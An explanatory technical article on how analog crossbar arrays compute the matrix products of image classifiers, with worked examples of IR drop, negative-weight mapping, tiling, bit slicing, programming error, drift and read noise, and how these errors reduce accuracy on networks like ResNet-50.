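# Errors in analog crossbars and the accuracy of large image classifiers

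## How a crossbar multiplies a matrix by a vector

An analog crossbar is a grid of wires with a programmable memory cell at each crossing. The cells store a matrix as electrical conductances. Conductance, the inverse of resistance, measures how easily a cell passes current. When a circuit puts voltages on the rows, the column currents are proportional to the product of the matrix and the vector of voltages. All the multiplications and additions happen at the same time, inside the memory. Sun, Zhang and colleagues, in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (2026), also describe crossbar circuits that solve systems of linear equations. But much of the interest in crossbars comes from neural networks, and image classifiers are a common test.

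A real array gets the product slightly wrong because the wires have resistance, the cells' conductances do not exactly match their intended values, and the converters at the edges round the inputs and outputs. Researchers call these errors non-idealities. In a large classifier, they pass through dozens of layers and can lower accuracy by many percentage points.

### Why classifiers spend their energy on matrix products

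A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Sze, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks*, write the work of one layer as

y_j = f(Σ_i W_ij x_i + b)

where the x_i are the layer's inputs, the W_ij are weights that training has fixed, b is a constant and f is a simple non-linear function. Leave out b and f, and the sums for all the outputs together make up one matrix-vector product. Each term costs a multiplication and an addition, which engineers count as one multiply-accumulate.

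These terms make up nearly all of a classifier's arithmetic. *Ristretto* (2016) counts 2.15 billion operations in one network's convolutional layers, which slide small filters over an image, and 117 million in all its other layers. *Hidden costs for inference with deep network on embedded system devices* (2026) timed four networks on small embedded devices and found that convolutions took over 70% of the running time. In transformers, a newer family of networks, matrix products also account for most of the encoder's computation, according to *The Cambrian Explosion of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication for Quantized Deep Learning Inference* (2025).

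A conventional chip keeps the weights in memory and moves them to its arithmetic units, which can take far more energy than the arithmetic itself. *Energy Efficient Software Hardware CoDesign for Machine Learning* (2026) gives the usual ratios: fetching a number from off-chip memory (DRAM) takes roughly 200 times the energy of a multiply-accumulate, and fetching it from on-chip memory (SRAM) takes about 10 times. The ratios are old. *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) traces the 200 to measurements on chips with 65-nanometre features, and gives about 6 for SRAM. It also notes that a fetched number may be used in many multiplications. Once each DRAM access supplies more than 200 of them, the arithmetic uses more energy than the access. Small networks fit on the chip and hardly use DRAM. Large ones do not fit, and *Memory-Centric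 Computing* (2025) reports that main memory takes more than 90% of the system's energy when commercial neural networks run on edge devices.

In a crossbar, the weights stay in place. *Using the IBM Analog In-Memory Hardware Acceleration Kit for Neural Network Training* (Le Gallo, Lammie and colleagues, 2023) cites a projection that a whole analog system would be 40 to 140 times as energy-efficient as an NVIDIA A100 graphics processor. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (Karfakis and Gupta, 2026) adds the condition that the model must fit on the arrays.

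### One product, step by step

A digital number arrives at each row. A digital-to-analog converter (DAC) turns it into a voltage proportional to the number, and the row wire delivers that voltage to every cell along it. By Ohm's law, a cell of conductance G under a voltage V passes a current I = G × V, so the cell has multiplied. All the cells of a column feed the same wire. Kirchhoff's current law requires the current leaving a junction to equal the current entering it, so the column wire carries the sum

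I_j = Σ_i G_ij V_i

and an analog-to-digital converter (ADC) at the end of the column turns this current back into a number.

*RxNN* (Jain, Sengupta and colleagues, 2018) simulates cells with resistances between 200 kilohms and 1.4 megohms, or conductances between 5 and about 0.7 microsiemens (µS). In a 2×2 array of such cells, 1 µS can represent one unit of weight and 0.1 volts one unit of input, so the input (2, 1) is applied as 0.2 volts and 0.1 volts.

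| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1, at 0.2 V | 4 µS passes 0.8 µA | 1 µS passes 0.2 µA |
| Row 2, at 0.1 V | 2 µS passes 0.2 µA | 5 µS passes 0.5 µA |
| Current leaving the column | 1.0 µA | 0.7 µA |

One unit of output is 1 µS times 0.1 V, or 0.1 µA, so the currents represent 10 and 7. Direct calculation gives the same results, 4×2 + 2×1 = 10 and 1×2 + 5×1 = 7.

The ADC then rounds each current to the nearest of its levels. Suppose it has 8 bits and covers 0 to 2 µA, the most either column could carry with inputs up to 0.2 V and cells up to 5 µS. Its 256 levels are then 7.8 nA apart. The 1.0 µA current falls exactly on a level, but the ADC rounds 0.7 µA to 0.703 µA, which represents 7.03 instead of 7.

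Some designs keep the voltage fixed, vary how long it is applied, and measure charge instead of current. For example, applying 0.1 V to row 1 for 20 nanoseconds and to row 2 for 10 nanoseconds produces charges of 10 and 7 femtocoulombs from the columns.

The gain grows with the size of the array. *ISAAC* (Shafiee, Nag and colleagues, 2016), an early and much-copied design, uses arrays of 128 rows and 128 columns, each of which performs 16,384 multiplications in one 100-nanosecond read. The converters offset much of the saving. In ISAAC, a unit of eight arrays draws about 24 milliwatts, of which the analog-to-digital converters use 16 and the memory cells 2.4. Designers therefore want as few conversions as possible, at low resolution.

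Several kinds of cell can do the job:

- Resistive RAM (ReRAM) grows or dissolves a conducting filament in an insulating layer, and the filament's width or composition sets the conductance.
- Phase-change memory (PCM) uses a material that conducts well when crystalline and badly when amorphous, and current pulses change the size of the amorphous part.
- Flash memory holds charge in a transistor, and the amount of charge sets how much current the transistor passes.

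The circuit around the cell also differs between cell types. *On the accuracy of analog neural network inference accelerators* (Xiao, Feinberg and colleagues, 2021) describes resistive cells that take the input as a voltage across the cell, and flash-type cells in which the input only switches a separate transistor on or off. Le Gallo and colleagues considered PCM arguably the most mature resistive type, although its conductances drift over time, and they saw no single best technology.

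### Negative weights

A conductance cannot be negative, but roughly half of a network's weights usually are. One solution is to represent each weight as the difference in conductance between two cells, called a differential pair. For example, a column with weights 3 and −2 and the same input (2, 1) should give 4. In the usual convention, one column of cells holds the positive weights, (3, 0) µS, and a partner column holds the sizes of the negative ones, (0, 2) µS. The columns pass 0.6 and 0.2 µA, and the difference of 0.4 µA represents 4.

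The alternative is to add a constant to every weight so that none is negative, then subtract the surplus from the result. Adding 2 turns the weights into (5, 0). The column passes 1.0 µA, which stands for 10. The surplus is 2 times the sum of the inputs, or 6, and subtracting it again leaves 4. This offset storage needs one cell per weight, where the differential pair needs two, but it also needs the sum of the inputs for every product. Digital logic or an additional column can compute that sum. ISAAC has such a column. Xiao and colleagues point out that if designers subtract the column's current directly from the others, its errors enter every output of the array.

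The choice affects errors as well as cell count. Most weights in a trained network are close to zero. Offset storage puts a zero weight in the middle of the conductance range, whereas a differential pair can leave both cells nearly off. Xiao and colleagues call the second arrangement proportional mapping, because conductance is proportional to the size of the weight. They calculated that in ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, it lowers the average conductance by orders of magnitude compared with offset storage, which leaves the average cell near half its maximum conductance. Lower conductance reduces the current, and several kinds of error grow with current.

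However, a differential pair gives a proportional mapping only if its cells switch off almost completely, and in some designs they don't. *RACE-AIMC* (Yousuf and Lueker-Boden, 2026) simulates pairs with conductances between 133 and 233 µS, read at 0.3 V. A zero weight leaves both cells at 133 µS, so each passes about 40 µA and the two currents cancel.

### Large matrices and precise numbers

The matrices in a classifier are often bigger than any practical array. Xiao and colleagues map ResNet-50 onto matrices with up to 4,608 inputs, and the designs they survey use between 8 and 1,024 rows at a time. Designers therefore cut the matrix into blocks and give each block its own array, or tile. According to Jain and colleagues, a matrix of P rows and Q columns takes ⌈P/M⌉ × ⌈Q/N⌉ tiles of M by N (the brackets mean rounding up), with zeros filling the unused edges. A matrix of 4,608 by 512 needs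 9 tiles of 512 by 512, or 144 tiles of 128 by 128, before any doubling for negative weights.

Each tile's ADCs convert a partial sum, and digital adders combine the results. With the smaller tiles, every output is the sum of 36 separately rounded numbers. Small tiles also use more conversion energy per multiplication, because each conversion covers fewer multiplications. But errors from cells and wires grow with the number of cells on a column, so a designer cannot just choose the largest array that the factory can make.

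A 16-bit weight would need a cell with 65,536 distinguishable levels, which no one can make reliably. Bit slicing instead spreads the digits of a weight over several cells. In an example from Xiao and colleagues, the matrix with rows (12, 58) and (29, 50) becomes 8 times the matrix with rows (1, 7) and (3, 6), plus the matrix with rows (4, 2) and (5, 2). Cells with eight levels can hold both parts. The array multiplies the input by each part separately, and digital logic multiplies the first result by 8 and adds the second.

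Inputs can be split into slices too. ISAAC stores a 16-bit weight in eight 2-bit cells and feeds in a 16-bit input one bit at a time, over 16 steps, so a simple switch can serve as the DAC. This also lowers the resolution the ADC needs. For 128 rows, 1-bit inputs and 2-bit cells, Shafiee and colleagues calculate 7 + 1 + 2 − 1 = 9 bits, which they reduce to 8 with an encoding for columns with large weights. The drawback is that each output of each array requires 8 × 16 = 128 conversions.

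Xiao and colleagues argue that slicing gives little protection against cell errors, even though each cell only has to hold one of a few well-separated levels. The ADC reads a sum over many cells, and small deviations add up in that sum whether or not the levels overlap. In their example, an 8-bit weight is stored in four 2-bit slices with offset storage, and every cell has a random error of the same size. The slices are multiplied by 64, 16, 4 and 1, so the signals add up to 85 units. Independent errors add as the square root of the sum of their squares, which is about 66. Slicing therefore improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of 85/66, or about 1.29, and even an unlimited number of 1-bit slices would not improve it by more than a factor of √3, about 1.73. Many designs skip slicing and store the full magnitude of a weight in one cell.

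### From convolutions to matrix products

In a convolutional layer, each output depends only on a small window of the image, and the same weights are used for every window. For example, the first layer of a small network in *PASCAL* (2025) takes a colour image of 32×32 pixels and applies 64 filters, each 3×3 pixels wide and 3 colours deep. Each filter has 27 weights and fills one column of the crossbar, so the 64 filters make a matrix of 27 rows and 64 columns. The 27 numbers under the window form the input vector, and one product gives all 64 outputs for that position. The window then moves by a pixel, and the process repeats until it has covered all 1,024 positions. The array's 27 × 64 = 1,728 weights are each used once per position, which gives 1,728 × 1,024 = 1,769,472 multiply-accumulates per image, the figure in *PASCAL*'s table.

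Digital libraries rewrite convolutions as matrix multiplications in much the same way. Crossbar designs also split each weight across several cells (slicing) and the matrix across several arrays (tiling). Shafiee and colleagues describe a layer with 4×4 filters, 16 input channels and 32 output channels. The window holds 256 numbers, so the matrix needs 256 rows, and 32 filters at eight cells per weight need 256 columns. The layer fills four 128×128 arrays.

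Digital circuits compute a classifier's non-linear functions and, in transformers, attention. Attention, the operation by which a transformer compares parts of its input with one another, multiplies two matrices that both change with every image, so there is no fixed matrix to store in a crossbar. Karfakis and Gupta, like others before them, also keep the first and last layers digital. So the accuracy reported for an "analog" network is usually the accuracy of a partly digital network.

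### The test images and the networks

Most accuracy figures for large classifiers come from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories with 1.2 million images for training. Researchers usually test on a separate set of 50,000. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are much easier to run. Their images are 32×32 pixels, in 10 or 100 categories, and each dataset has 10,000 test images.

ResNet-50 is a convolutional network with 50 layers and about 25.6 million weights. Its shortcut connections add the input of a block of layers to the block's output. ViT-B/16 is an image transformer that splits the picture into squares of 16×16 pixels and processes them as a sequence. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that ViT-B/16 has about 86 million weights and needs 17.6 billion multiply-accumulates per image, compared with 4.1 billion for ResNet-50.

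Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which the network's highest-scoring label is correct. Older work often gives top-5 error, the share for which the correct label is not among the five highest. In digital arithmetic, the version of ResNet-50 that Xiao and colleagues use reaches about 76.5% on ImageNet, and Karfakis and Gupta's baseline for ViT-B/16 is 84.5%. The loss from analog hardware is the drop from such a baseline in percentage points, and one point is 500 images on the full test set.

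Simulating every cell is slow, so some studies test on fewer images. Xiao and colleagues ran their sensitivity tests on 1,000 images, so each percentage point of accuracy represents ten images. The error-free network scores 77.5% on this subset, a point higher than on the full set. The choice of dataset matters even more. They found that networks trained on ImageNet were far more sensitive to the same random cell errors than networks trained on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

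## IR drop along the wires

In a perfect crossbar, every cell on a row receives the full input voltage, and a column wire has the same voltage from top to bottom. Real wires have resistance, and a current I through a resistance R causes a voltage drop of I × R, called IR drop. A row's voltage therefore falls with distance from its driver, and a column's voltage rises with distance from its foot, where the sensing circuit collects the current. Both changes reduce the voltage across the cell that joins the two wires, so the cell passes too little current.

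The voltage loss at one cell depends on the other cells that share its wires. *X-CHANGR* (2019) illustrates this with a 2×2 array. The second column draws its current through an extra piece of row wire, so its cells receive less voltage than those of the first column. The difference depends on the current, and hence on the stored conductances and the inputs.

### One column, cell by cell

The easiest case to calculate is a single column of M equal cells, each with conductance G. Every row supplies the same voltage V without loss, and the circuit at the foot of the column holds that end at 0 volts. Each wire segment between neighboring cells has resistance r, as does the segment between the lowest cell and the foot.

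Suppose first that the wire hardly disturbs the currents, so that each cell still passes GV. The lowest piece of wire carries the current of all M cells, the next piece carries that of M − 1 cells, and the top piece carries that of just one. The farthest cell sits behind all M pieces and loses

rGV × (M + (M − 1) + … + 1) = rGV × M(M + 1)/2

As a fraction of V, this is rGM(M + 1)/2. A cell k places from the foot sits behind only the k lowest pieces and loses the fraction rGk(2M + 1 − k)/2. Averaging that over all the cells gives the fraction missing from the column's total current:

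rG(M + 1)(2M + 1)/6

For large M, the relative loss is about rGM²/2 for the farthest cell and about two thirds of that, rGM²/3, for the sum.

Jain and colleagues use an r of 4.6 ohms for RxNN's columns, and their most conductive cell has a resistance of 200 kilohms, so rG is 4.6/200,000, or 0.000023. With 64 rows, the farthest cell loses 0.000023 × 2,080, or 4.8%, of its voltage, and the column sum falls by 0.000023 × 1,397.5, or 3.2%.

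With 512 rows, the first formula gives 3.02, which would mean the impossible result that the farthest cell loses about three times the applied voltage. The approximation fails because it assumes that every cell passes its full current. A cell that receives less voltage passes less current, which reduces the drop along the wire.

The exact answer needs one equation per cell. If u_k is the voltage across cell k, Kirchhoff's current law gives

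u_(k+1) − 2u_k + u_(k−1) = rG × u_k

with u_0 = V at the foot and no current beyond the top cell. The solution is a hyperbolic cosine, and the fraction of the ideal current that reaches the foot is very nearly tanh(λ)/λ, where λ = M√(rG). With RxNN's values, the two calculations compare as follows.

| Rows | Farthest cell, first order | Farthest cell, exact | Column sum, first order | Column sum, exact |
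|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4.8% | 4.6% | 3.2% | 3.1% |
| 128 | 19.0% | 16.4% | 12.7% | 11.0% |
| 256 | 75.7% | 46.1% | 50.5% | 31.6% |
| 512 | 302% | 83.0% | 202% | 60.0% |

The exact solution also shows that a column's current saturates as the column gets longer. However many of these cells a column has, it never passes more current than about 208 of them would pass through a wire with no resistance.

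These figures are a worst case for the column, since they assume every cell is at its highest conductance and every input is fully on. Jain and colleagues simulated arrays of at most 64×64, so the figures for larger arrays are extrapolated from their results. The table also ignores the row wires, which have a resistance of 1 ohm per cell in RxNN. By the same formula, the last of 64 columns receives about 1.0% less voltage than the driver supplies, and the cell farthest from both the driver and the foot of the column loses nearly 6%.

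### What makes the drop larger or smaller

As long as the loss is small, it is proportional to rGM². It doesn't depend on the read voltage V, so a higher voltage gives more current but the same percentage error. Halving the number of rows cuts the loss to a quarter, which is the main argument for small tiles despite the extra conversions. *Design Space Exploration of In-Memory Computing Implementations for Discrete Fourier Transform* (2026) found that large crossbars severely degraded the signal-to-noise ratio and that smaller tiles kept it acceptable. In the same study, arrays of ferroelectric tunnel junctions were much less sensitive than arrays of resistive RAM, which lost 5 decibels even at the smallest tile size.

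*Acceleration of Deep Neural Network Training with Resistive Cross-Point Devices* (2016) set an early design rule that the number of cells on a line times the line's total resistance, divided by the resistance of one cell, should not exceed 10%. This is the same product, rGM², so by the formulas above the farthest cell would lose about 5% at the limit and the sum about 3.3%. For an array of 4,096 by 4,096, the rule requires an average cell resistance of at least 24 megohms, 120 times the lowest cell resistance in RxNN.

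The wire resistance per cell, r, depends on the metal and the length of wire per cell. RxNN assumes 3.3 ohms per micrometre, so its 4.6 ohms correspond to about 1.4 micrometres of wire, roughly the length of the magnetic device it simulates (1.28 micrometres). *A self-heating electrochemical cell with nine decades of programmable linear resistance* (2025) uses a much lower typical value of 0.35 ohms. With this wire, the 512-row column in the table would lose 13% of its sum instead of 60%. Chen and Indiveri (2024), in *Scaling Effects of Transistor Leakage Current and IR Drop*, estimate about 2.5 ohms for a 22-nanometre process and expect the value to rise as processes shrink, because the wires become thinner. Views also differ on how much IR drop matters, and Karfakis and Gupta call it negligible in their tests.

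Cells with higher resistance draw less current through the wires, but raising the resistance can make cells less stable, according to *Emerging Nonvolatile Memories for Machine Learning* (2023). Chen and Indiveri modelled reading a single cell in an array where each cell has its own transistor. The other transistors in the column are off, but each still leaks about 40 picoamps, and in a long column the leakage can swamp the current of a high-resistance cell. For cells whose highest and lowest conductances differ by a factor of 10, they recommend a low-state resistance between 20 and 150 kilohms. The upper limit is probably looser for matrix products, because many rows are on at once and fewer transistors leak.

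IR drop is much worse in a matrix product than in a single read, so an array that works well as a memory can be a poor multiplier. With 2.5 ohms of wire per cell, a 512-row column puts 1.28 kilohms in series with the farthest cell. If that cell has a resistance of 100 kilohms and is the only one being read, the wire reduces its current by about 1.3%. When all 512 cells are on at that resistance, their currents share the wire, and the farthest cell loses about 85% of its voltage.

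The **on/off ratio** is the ratio between the highest and lowest conductance that a cell can hold. *GENIEx* (Chakraborty, Ali and colleagues, 2020) simulated arrays with HSPICE, a commercial circuit simulator, and measured how far each output current fell short of the ideal. The shortfall grew with larger arrays, more conductive cells and lower on/off ratios. The ratio affects the shortfall because it determines how much current flows through cells that store small weights. If the highest conductance is 10 µS, a cell at the bottom of its range has 1 µS when the ratio is 10, but 5 µS when the ratio is 2. A column full of such cells would have five times the IR drop at the lower ratio.

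*Implementation of Multilayer Perceptron Network with Highly Uniform Passive Memristive Crossbar Circuits* (2017) notes that the weights of a properly trained network usually put the average cell near the bottom of the conductance range. Typical currents are therefore far below the worst case, and proportional mapping lowers them further.

A design can also let positive and negative contributions cancel along the column wire, so that the wire carries only the net current. *Rapid yet accurate Tile-circuit and device modeling for Analog In-Memory Computing* (Luquin, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) simulates a phase-change tile of this kind with 512 rows, in which the sign of each input sets the direction of the voltage across a pair of cells. Over 200 sets of random weights and inputs, the standard deviation of the error was 2.54% of that of the correct outputs. A simplified model that included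 only IR drop gave 2.31%, so IR drop accounted for most of the circuit's error even with this cancellation.

According to *Current Opinions on Memristor-Accelerated Machine Learning Hardware* (2025), subtracting the two currents inside the cell reduces the IR drop on one of the cell's two lines but not on the other.

### Drivers and sensing circuits

Current also passes through the circuits at the edges of the array. The driver at the start of a row has some resistance, and the sensing circuit at the foot of a column may too. These resistances affect all the cells on a line equally, whereas wire resistance affects distant cells more than near ones.

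Chakraborty, Roy and Roy (2017), in *Technology Aware Training in Memristive Neuromorphic Systems based on non-ideal Synaptic Crossbars*, give simple formulas for both. If a column's cells have a total conductance S and the sensing circuit has resistance R_sense, the output current falls from its ideal value to

I = I_ideal / (1 + R_sense × S)

A driver with resistance R_driver likewise reduces the voltage on its row to about V/(1 + R_driver × S), where S is now the total conductance of the row. They consider 200 to 800 ohms realistic for the driver and 0 to 200 ohms for the sensing circuit.

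A line of 64 of RxNN's most conductive cells has a total conductance of 320 µS. A sensing resistance of 200 ohms then reduces the output by 6%, about twice as much as the column wire does. A driver resistance of 200 ohms also reduces the output by 6%, and one of 800 ohms reduces it by 20%.

The wire matters more in larger arrays because its loss grows with the square of the number of cells on the line, while these other losses grow in proportion to that number, at least while they are small. The wire's loss exceeds that of a resistance R when M is greater than about 3R/r. For 200 ohms, that is about 130 rows with RxNN's column wire and about 1,700 with 0.35 ohms per cell. Jain and colleagues saw a similar shift in their circuit simulations, where the input circuits caused most of the error in small arrays and the wires and sensing circuits became equally important in larger ones.

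An amplifier can remove most of the sensing loss by holding the foot of the column at a constant voltage. In the tile that Luquin and colleagues simulated, the amplifier holds the foot within a few millivolts of 400 millivolts as the current changes. The cells are read with 200 millivolts, so the remaining error is one or two percent of the signal. The amplifier does not correct the voltage drop along the wire above it, so the voltage there still varies from cell to cell.

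### Currents that run backwards

If a column's voltage rises above that of a weakly driven row, current flows from the column back into the row through the cell between them. Jain and colleagues call such a route a sneak path and give an example with three rows and two columns. All six cells have a resistance of 20 kilohms, and the rows receive 0.2, 0.01 and 0.2 volts. In the second column, the current through the middle cell flows back towards the 0.01-volt input.

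A simplified version of the example, with one column and all the parasitic resistance at its foot, shows how this happens. If the foot were held at 0 volts, the three cells would pass 10, 0.5 and 10 µA, or 20.5 µA in total. With 1 kilohm at the foot, the column rises to 17.8 millivolts and each cell passes 0.89 µA less. The outer cells still pass about 9.1 µA each, but the middle one goes from 0.5 to −0.39 µA. The output is 17.8 µA, a loss of 13%.

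All three cells lose the same amount of current. The middle cell's current reverses because its intended value is smaller than that loss, so the reversal is not a separate kind of error. It happens once the resistance at the foot of the column exceeds about 526 ohms. Wires of a few ohms cannot cause it in a column of three cells, but in longer columns more rows drive current through the same resistance. With 63 other rows at 0.2 volts, about 17 ohms would be enough.

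Chakraborty, Roy and Roy leave sneak paths out of their model. They argue that in a matrix product all the inputs are active at once and have the same polarity, so even the shortest sneak path has only a small voltage across it. Their formulas agreed with circuit simulations. Their argument is consistent with the RxNN example, where the reversed current is small compared with the currents in the outer cells. But it applies only to the sneak-path currents, not to the drop in the outer cells, which accounts for most of the error.

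Sneak paths are considered a bigger problem in memory chips, where a read selects one cell and leaves the other rows and columns at an intermediate voltage. Currents through the unselected cells can then make the selected cell hard to read. *Future Large-Scale Memristive Device Crossbar Arrays* (2015) simulated such reads in a 64×64 array with the unselected lines at half the read voltage. The margin for distinguishing high from low conductance fell by half as wire resistance rose from 5 to 320 ohms. A crossbar computing a matrix product has no unselected lines, because the circuit drives every row and senses every column.

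### One matrix that includes the wires

According to *XbarSim* (2024), an array of M rows and N columns has 3MN resistors and 2MN unknown voltages, so a 64×64 array has 12,288 resistors and 8,192 unknown voltages. To calculate the currents, a circuit simulator would have to solve this circuit again for every input vector, and an image classifier applies thousands of vectors per image. RxNN solves the circuit equations only once, before any input arrives.

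This works because the circuit consists only of resistors whose currents are proportional to their voltages. In such a circuit, doubling every input doubles every current, and the currents from two inputs applied together are the sum of the currents from each alone. Any circuit with these two properties multiplies its inputs by a fixed matrix. An engineer could find the matrix by applying 1 volt to one row at a time, with the other rows at 0 volts, and recording the column currents.

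A column of two cells shows the result. Give both cells a conductance of 10 µS, and exaggerate the wire to 10 kilohms per piece, more than 2,000 times RxNN's value, so that rG is 0.1. If v_1 is the voltage across the far cell and v_2 that across the near one, the circuit laws give

V_1 = 1.2 v_1 + 0.1 v_2

V_2 = 0.1 v_1 + 1.1 v_2

Solving for v_1 and v_2 and adding the two cell currents gives an output of 7.63 µS × V_1 + 8.40 µS × V_2. The column behaves like a perfect one with conductances of 7.63 and 8.40 µS instead of 10 and 10, and the far cell loses more effective conductance. These effective conductances are the same for every input, even though the voltage across each cell depends on both inputs.

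Jain and colleagues do the same for a whole array. Each unknown V_ij is the voltage across the cell in row i and column j. They write two expressions for the voltage at the point where each cell meets its row wire.

One way to calculate the row wire's voltage at cell i of column j is to start at the foot of the column. The row wire's voltage there is V_ij, the voltage across the cell, plus the column wire's voltage at the cell. Each cell x in the column raises the column wire's voltage at cell i by its own current, G_xj × V_xj, times the resistance that the currents from cells x and i share on their way to the foot, including the sensing resistance. This gives M equations per column.

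The second way starts at the driver. The voltage at the same point is the input voltage minus the drop along the row wire. Each cell in the row contributes to that drop its current times the resistance of the wire shared by its path from the driver and the path to cell (i, j). This gives N equations per row.

Setting the two expressions equal eliminates the voltages of the wires and leaves MN equations:

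V_ij + (drop along column j) + (drop along row i) = Vin_i

Every voltage drop along the wires is a sum of cell voltages multiplied by known conductances and resistances, so one matrix inversion gives every cell voltage V_ij in terms of the inputs. Multiplying each V_ij by its cell's conductance and summing over each column gives the output currents. Each input voltage appears N times in the equations, once for each cell on its row. Adding the coefficients that multiply the same input gives an effective M × N matrix, the same size as the original.

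The result is exact for a circuit of fixed resistors. In a comparison on a 64×64 array that also included the converters, RxNN's errors differed from HSPICE's by at most 0.28 percentage points. For MNSIM, an older and simpler model, the difference was as large as 3.51 points.

The inversion is the slowest step. Building the model took 0.038 seconds for a 16×16 array, 1.2 seconds for 32×32 and 61 seconds for 64×64. Doubling the side of the array quadruples the number of equations, and the time needed to invert a dense matrix grows with the cube of its size, so each doubling should eventually multiply the time by 64. At that rate a 128×128 array would take more than an hour. The matrix for a 512×512 array would fill about 550 gigabytes. ResNet-50's 25.6 million weights fill at least 6,250 arrays of 64×64, which would take more than four days to model one after another. Each simulated chip needs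 a new set of matrices because it has its own random cell errors.

After that, each product requires only an ordinary matrix multiplication, which is about five orders of magnitude faster than HSPICE. A whole classifier runs 2.5 times slower than in the unmodified software. This speed allowed Jain and colleagues to test networks on ImageNet, where they found accuracy losses of up to 32 points.

The method stops being exact if the circuit changes with the input, as it does when a cell's conductance depends on the voltage or when a design disconnects rows whose input is zero. The resistance of RxNN's input converters also depends on the digital input, so Jain and colleagues leave the converters out of the matrix and calculate their effect separately for each input. *GENIEx* classes wire resistance as a linear error that does not depend on the data, although Jain and colleagues stress how much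 their errors vary with the data.

Other methods handle large arrays with less computation. *MemIntelli* (2025) replaces the inversion with an iterative solver, which brought the error below one part in a thousand within 20 iterations on a 1024×1024 array. Luquin and colleagues treat each column separately and divide its 512 cells into groups of 64. Starting at the top, they replace each group and its piece of wire with one equivalent voltage source and one resistor, then merge these with the group below, until a single source and resistor represent the whole column. Their inputs are pulses of different lengths, so they repeat the reduction every nanosecond as pulses end.

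*Hardware-aware training for large-scale and diverse deep learning inference workloads* (2023) approximates the IR drop with a formula instead of solving the circuit exactly. The formula estimates the column's total current from the weights and inputs, then converts it into a loss of current that is larger for cells farther from the foot of the column. For 512 rows, 0.35 ohms of wire per cell and every cell fully on at 5 µS, the formula gives a loss of 12.8%, compared with 13.0% from the exact solution.

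IBM's simulation toolkit includes a fast model of this kind. In *Using the IBM Analog In-Memory Hardware Acceleration Kit*, Le Gallo and colleagues warn that it holds only if the ratio of wire conductance to cell conductance is close to the default of about 571,000. In RxNN, the ratio for column wires is about 43,000. With RxNN's values and 512 rows, the formula would predict that a fully driven column loses more than four times its current.

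## Programming error, read noise and drift

IR drop would distort a product even if every cell held exactly its intended conductance, but real cells do not hold it exactly. Some have manufacturing defects, and programming slightly misses its target. Repeated reads of the same cell then give slightly different currents, and the stored conductance drifts over the following days.

An error's effect on a classifier depends on when the error occurs. A programming error gives the array a slightly wrong matrix, which is then used for every image. Read noise gives a slightly different matrix at each reading. Drift changes the matrix slowly, so an accuracy measured just after programming may not hold a day later.

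### Faults and variation between cells

Some cells cannot change their conductance. *CRIMP* (Huai, Kong and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which 9.04% of resistive cells were stuck at high resistance and 1.75% at low resistance. In a differential pair, a cell stuck at high resistance often does no harm, because most cells should be nearly off anyway, but a cell stuck at low resistance adds a weight of the largest possible size at its position.

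Cells that do switch respond differently to the same pulse. Better manufacturing can reduce the variation between devices, but a single device would still reach a different resistance each time, because its filament forms and breaks at random. Huai and colleagues model the actual resistance as r′ = r × e^θ, where r is the intended resistance and θ is drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero. If θ has a standard deviation of 0.1, about two thirds of the cells end up within roughly 10% of their intended resistance.

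### Programming to a target

Most designs reduce this variation by applying a pulse, reading the cell, and repeating until the conductance falls within an acceptance range around the target. In *All-in-One Analog AI Accelerator*, Falcone, Clerico and colleagues (2025) tested acceptance ranges on 32 ReRAM cells with conductances between about 10 and 90 µS. Programming to within 2% of the target took 11 pulses per cell on average and left a standard deviation below 1 µS. Programming to within 0.2% took 89 pulses and left a standard deviation below 0.1 µS.

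Phase-change cells can also be programmed to within 1 or 2% of their targets, as Syed, Coccia and colleagues (2026) showed in *Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads*. They then measured whole matrix products on a small array and found them accurate to more than 5 bits, compared with the 3 to 4 bits they report for earlier hardware.

Both results come from laboratory arrays with fewer than a hundred cells. *HARP* (2026) assumes much larger programming errors in its simulations, 5 to 10% of the maximum conductance, based on measurements from larger ReRAM circuits.

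### Drift and relaxation

In phase-change memory, the amorphous part of a cell conducts less and less as time passes. The usual model is a power law:

G(t) = G(t₀) × (t/t₀)^(−ν)

where t₀ is a reference time after programming and ν is the drift coefficient. Syed and colleagues reduced ν by placing a thin conducting layer next to the phase-change material, so that the read current can bypass the amorphous part. Their best design has a median ν of 0.006 with the cells in their least conductive state. Between one second and one day after programming, such a cell loses 6.6% of its conductance, and the second day takes only another 0.4%. They report coefficients up to 20 times smaller than in conventional phase-change cells. A cell with a ν of 0.12 would keep only about a quarter of its conductance after the first day.

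If every cell had the same ν, all the outputs would shrink by the same factor, and one multiplication could restore them. Differences in ν between cells are harder to correct. A cell with a ν of 0.008 loses 8.7% of its conductance in the first day, about two percentage points more than a cell with a ν of 0.006.

ReRAM cells relax instead, and most of the change comes within a second of programming. Falcone and colleagues attribute it to the random motion of defects in the switching layer. Ten minutes after programming, the standard deviation of their cells' conductance had grown from under 0.1 µS to 0.6 µS, so most of the precision gained from the 89 pulses was lost. After an hour, the average conductance had also fallen by 0.7 µS. Each change was about the same size at every conductance level.

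They then simulated products on a 64×64 array. Rounding in the converters caused most of the error for the first hour, and relaxation caused most of it after that. In a 256×256 array, IR drop was the largest error. Their cells appear to be better than most. *Efficient Calibration for RRAM-based In-Memory Computing using DoRA* (2025) reports that the change in existing ReRAM is generally less than 20% of the target.

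### Noise at each reading

Luquin and colleagues measured the current through phase-change cells at a constant voltage. The current fluctuated with a 1/f spectrum, in which slow changes are stronger than fast ones. Cells with higher conductance had more noise in absolute terms but less relative to their signal. In the 512-row column described above, read noise caused about as much error as IR drop. Together they raised the total error without doubling it, as expected if they are independent. Two independent errors of 2.5% combine to √(2.5² + 2.5²), or about 3.5%.

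Falcone and colleagues give a read noise of 0.2 to 2% of the target conductance for their type of ReRAM, and leave it out of their simulations because relaxation is much larger.

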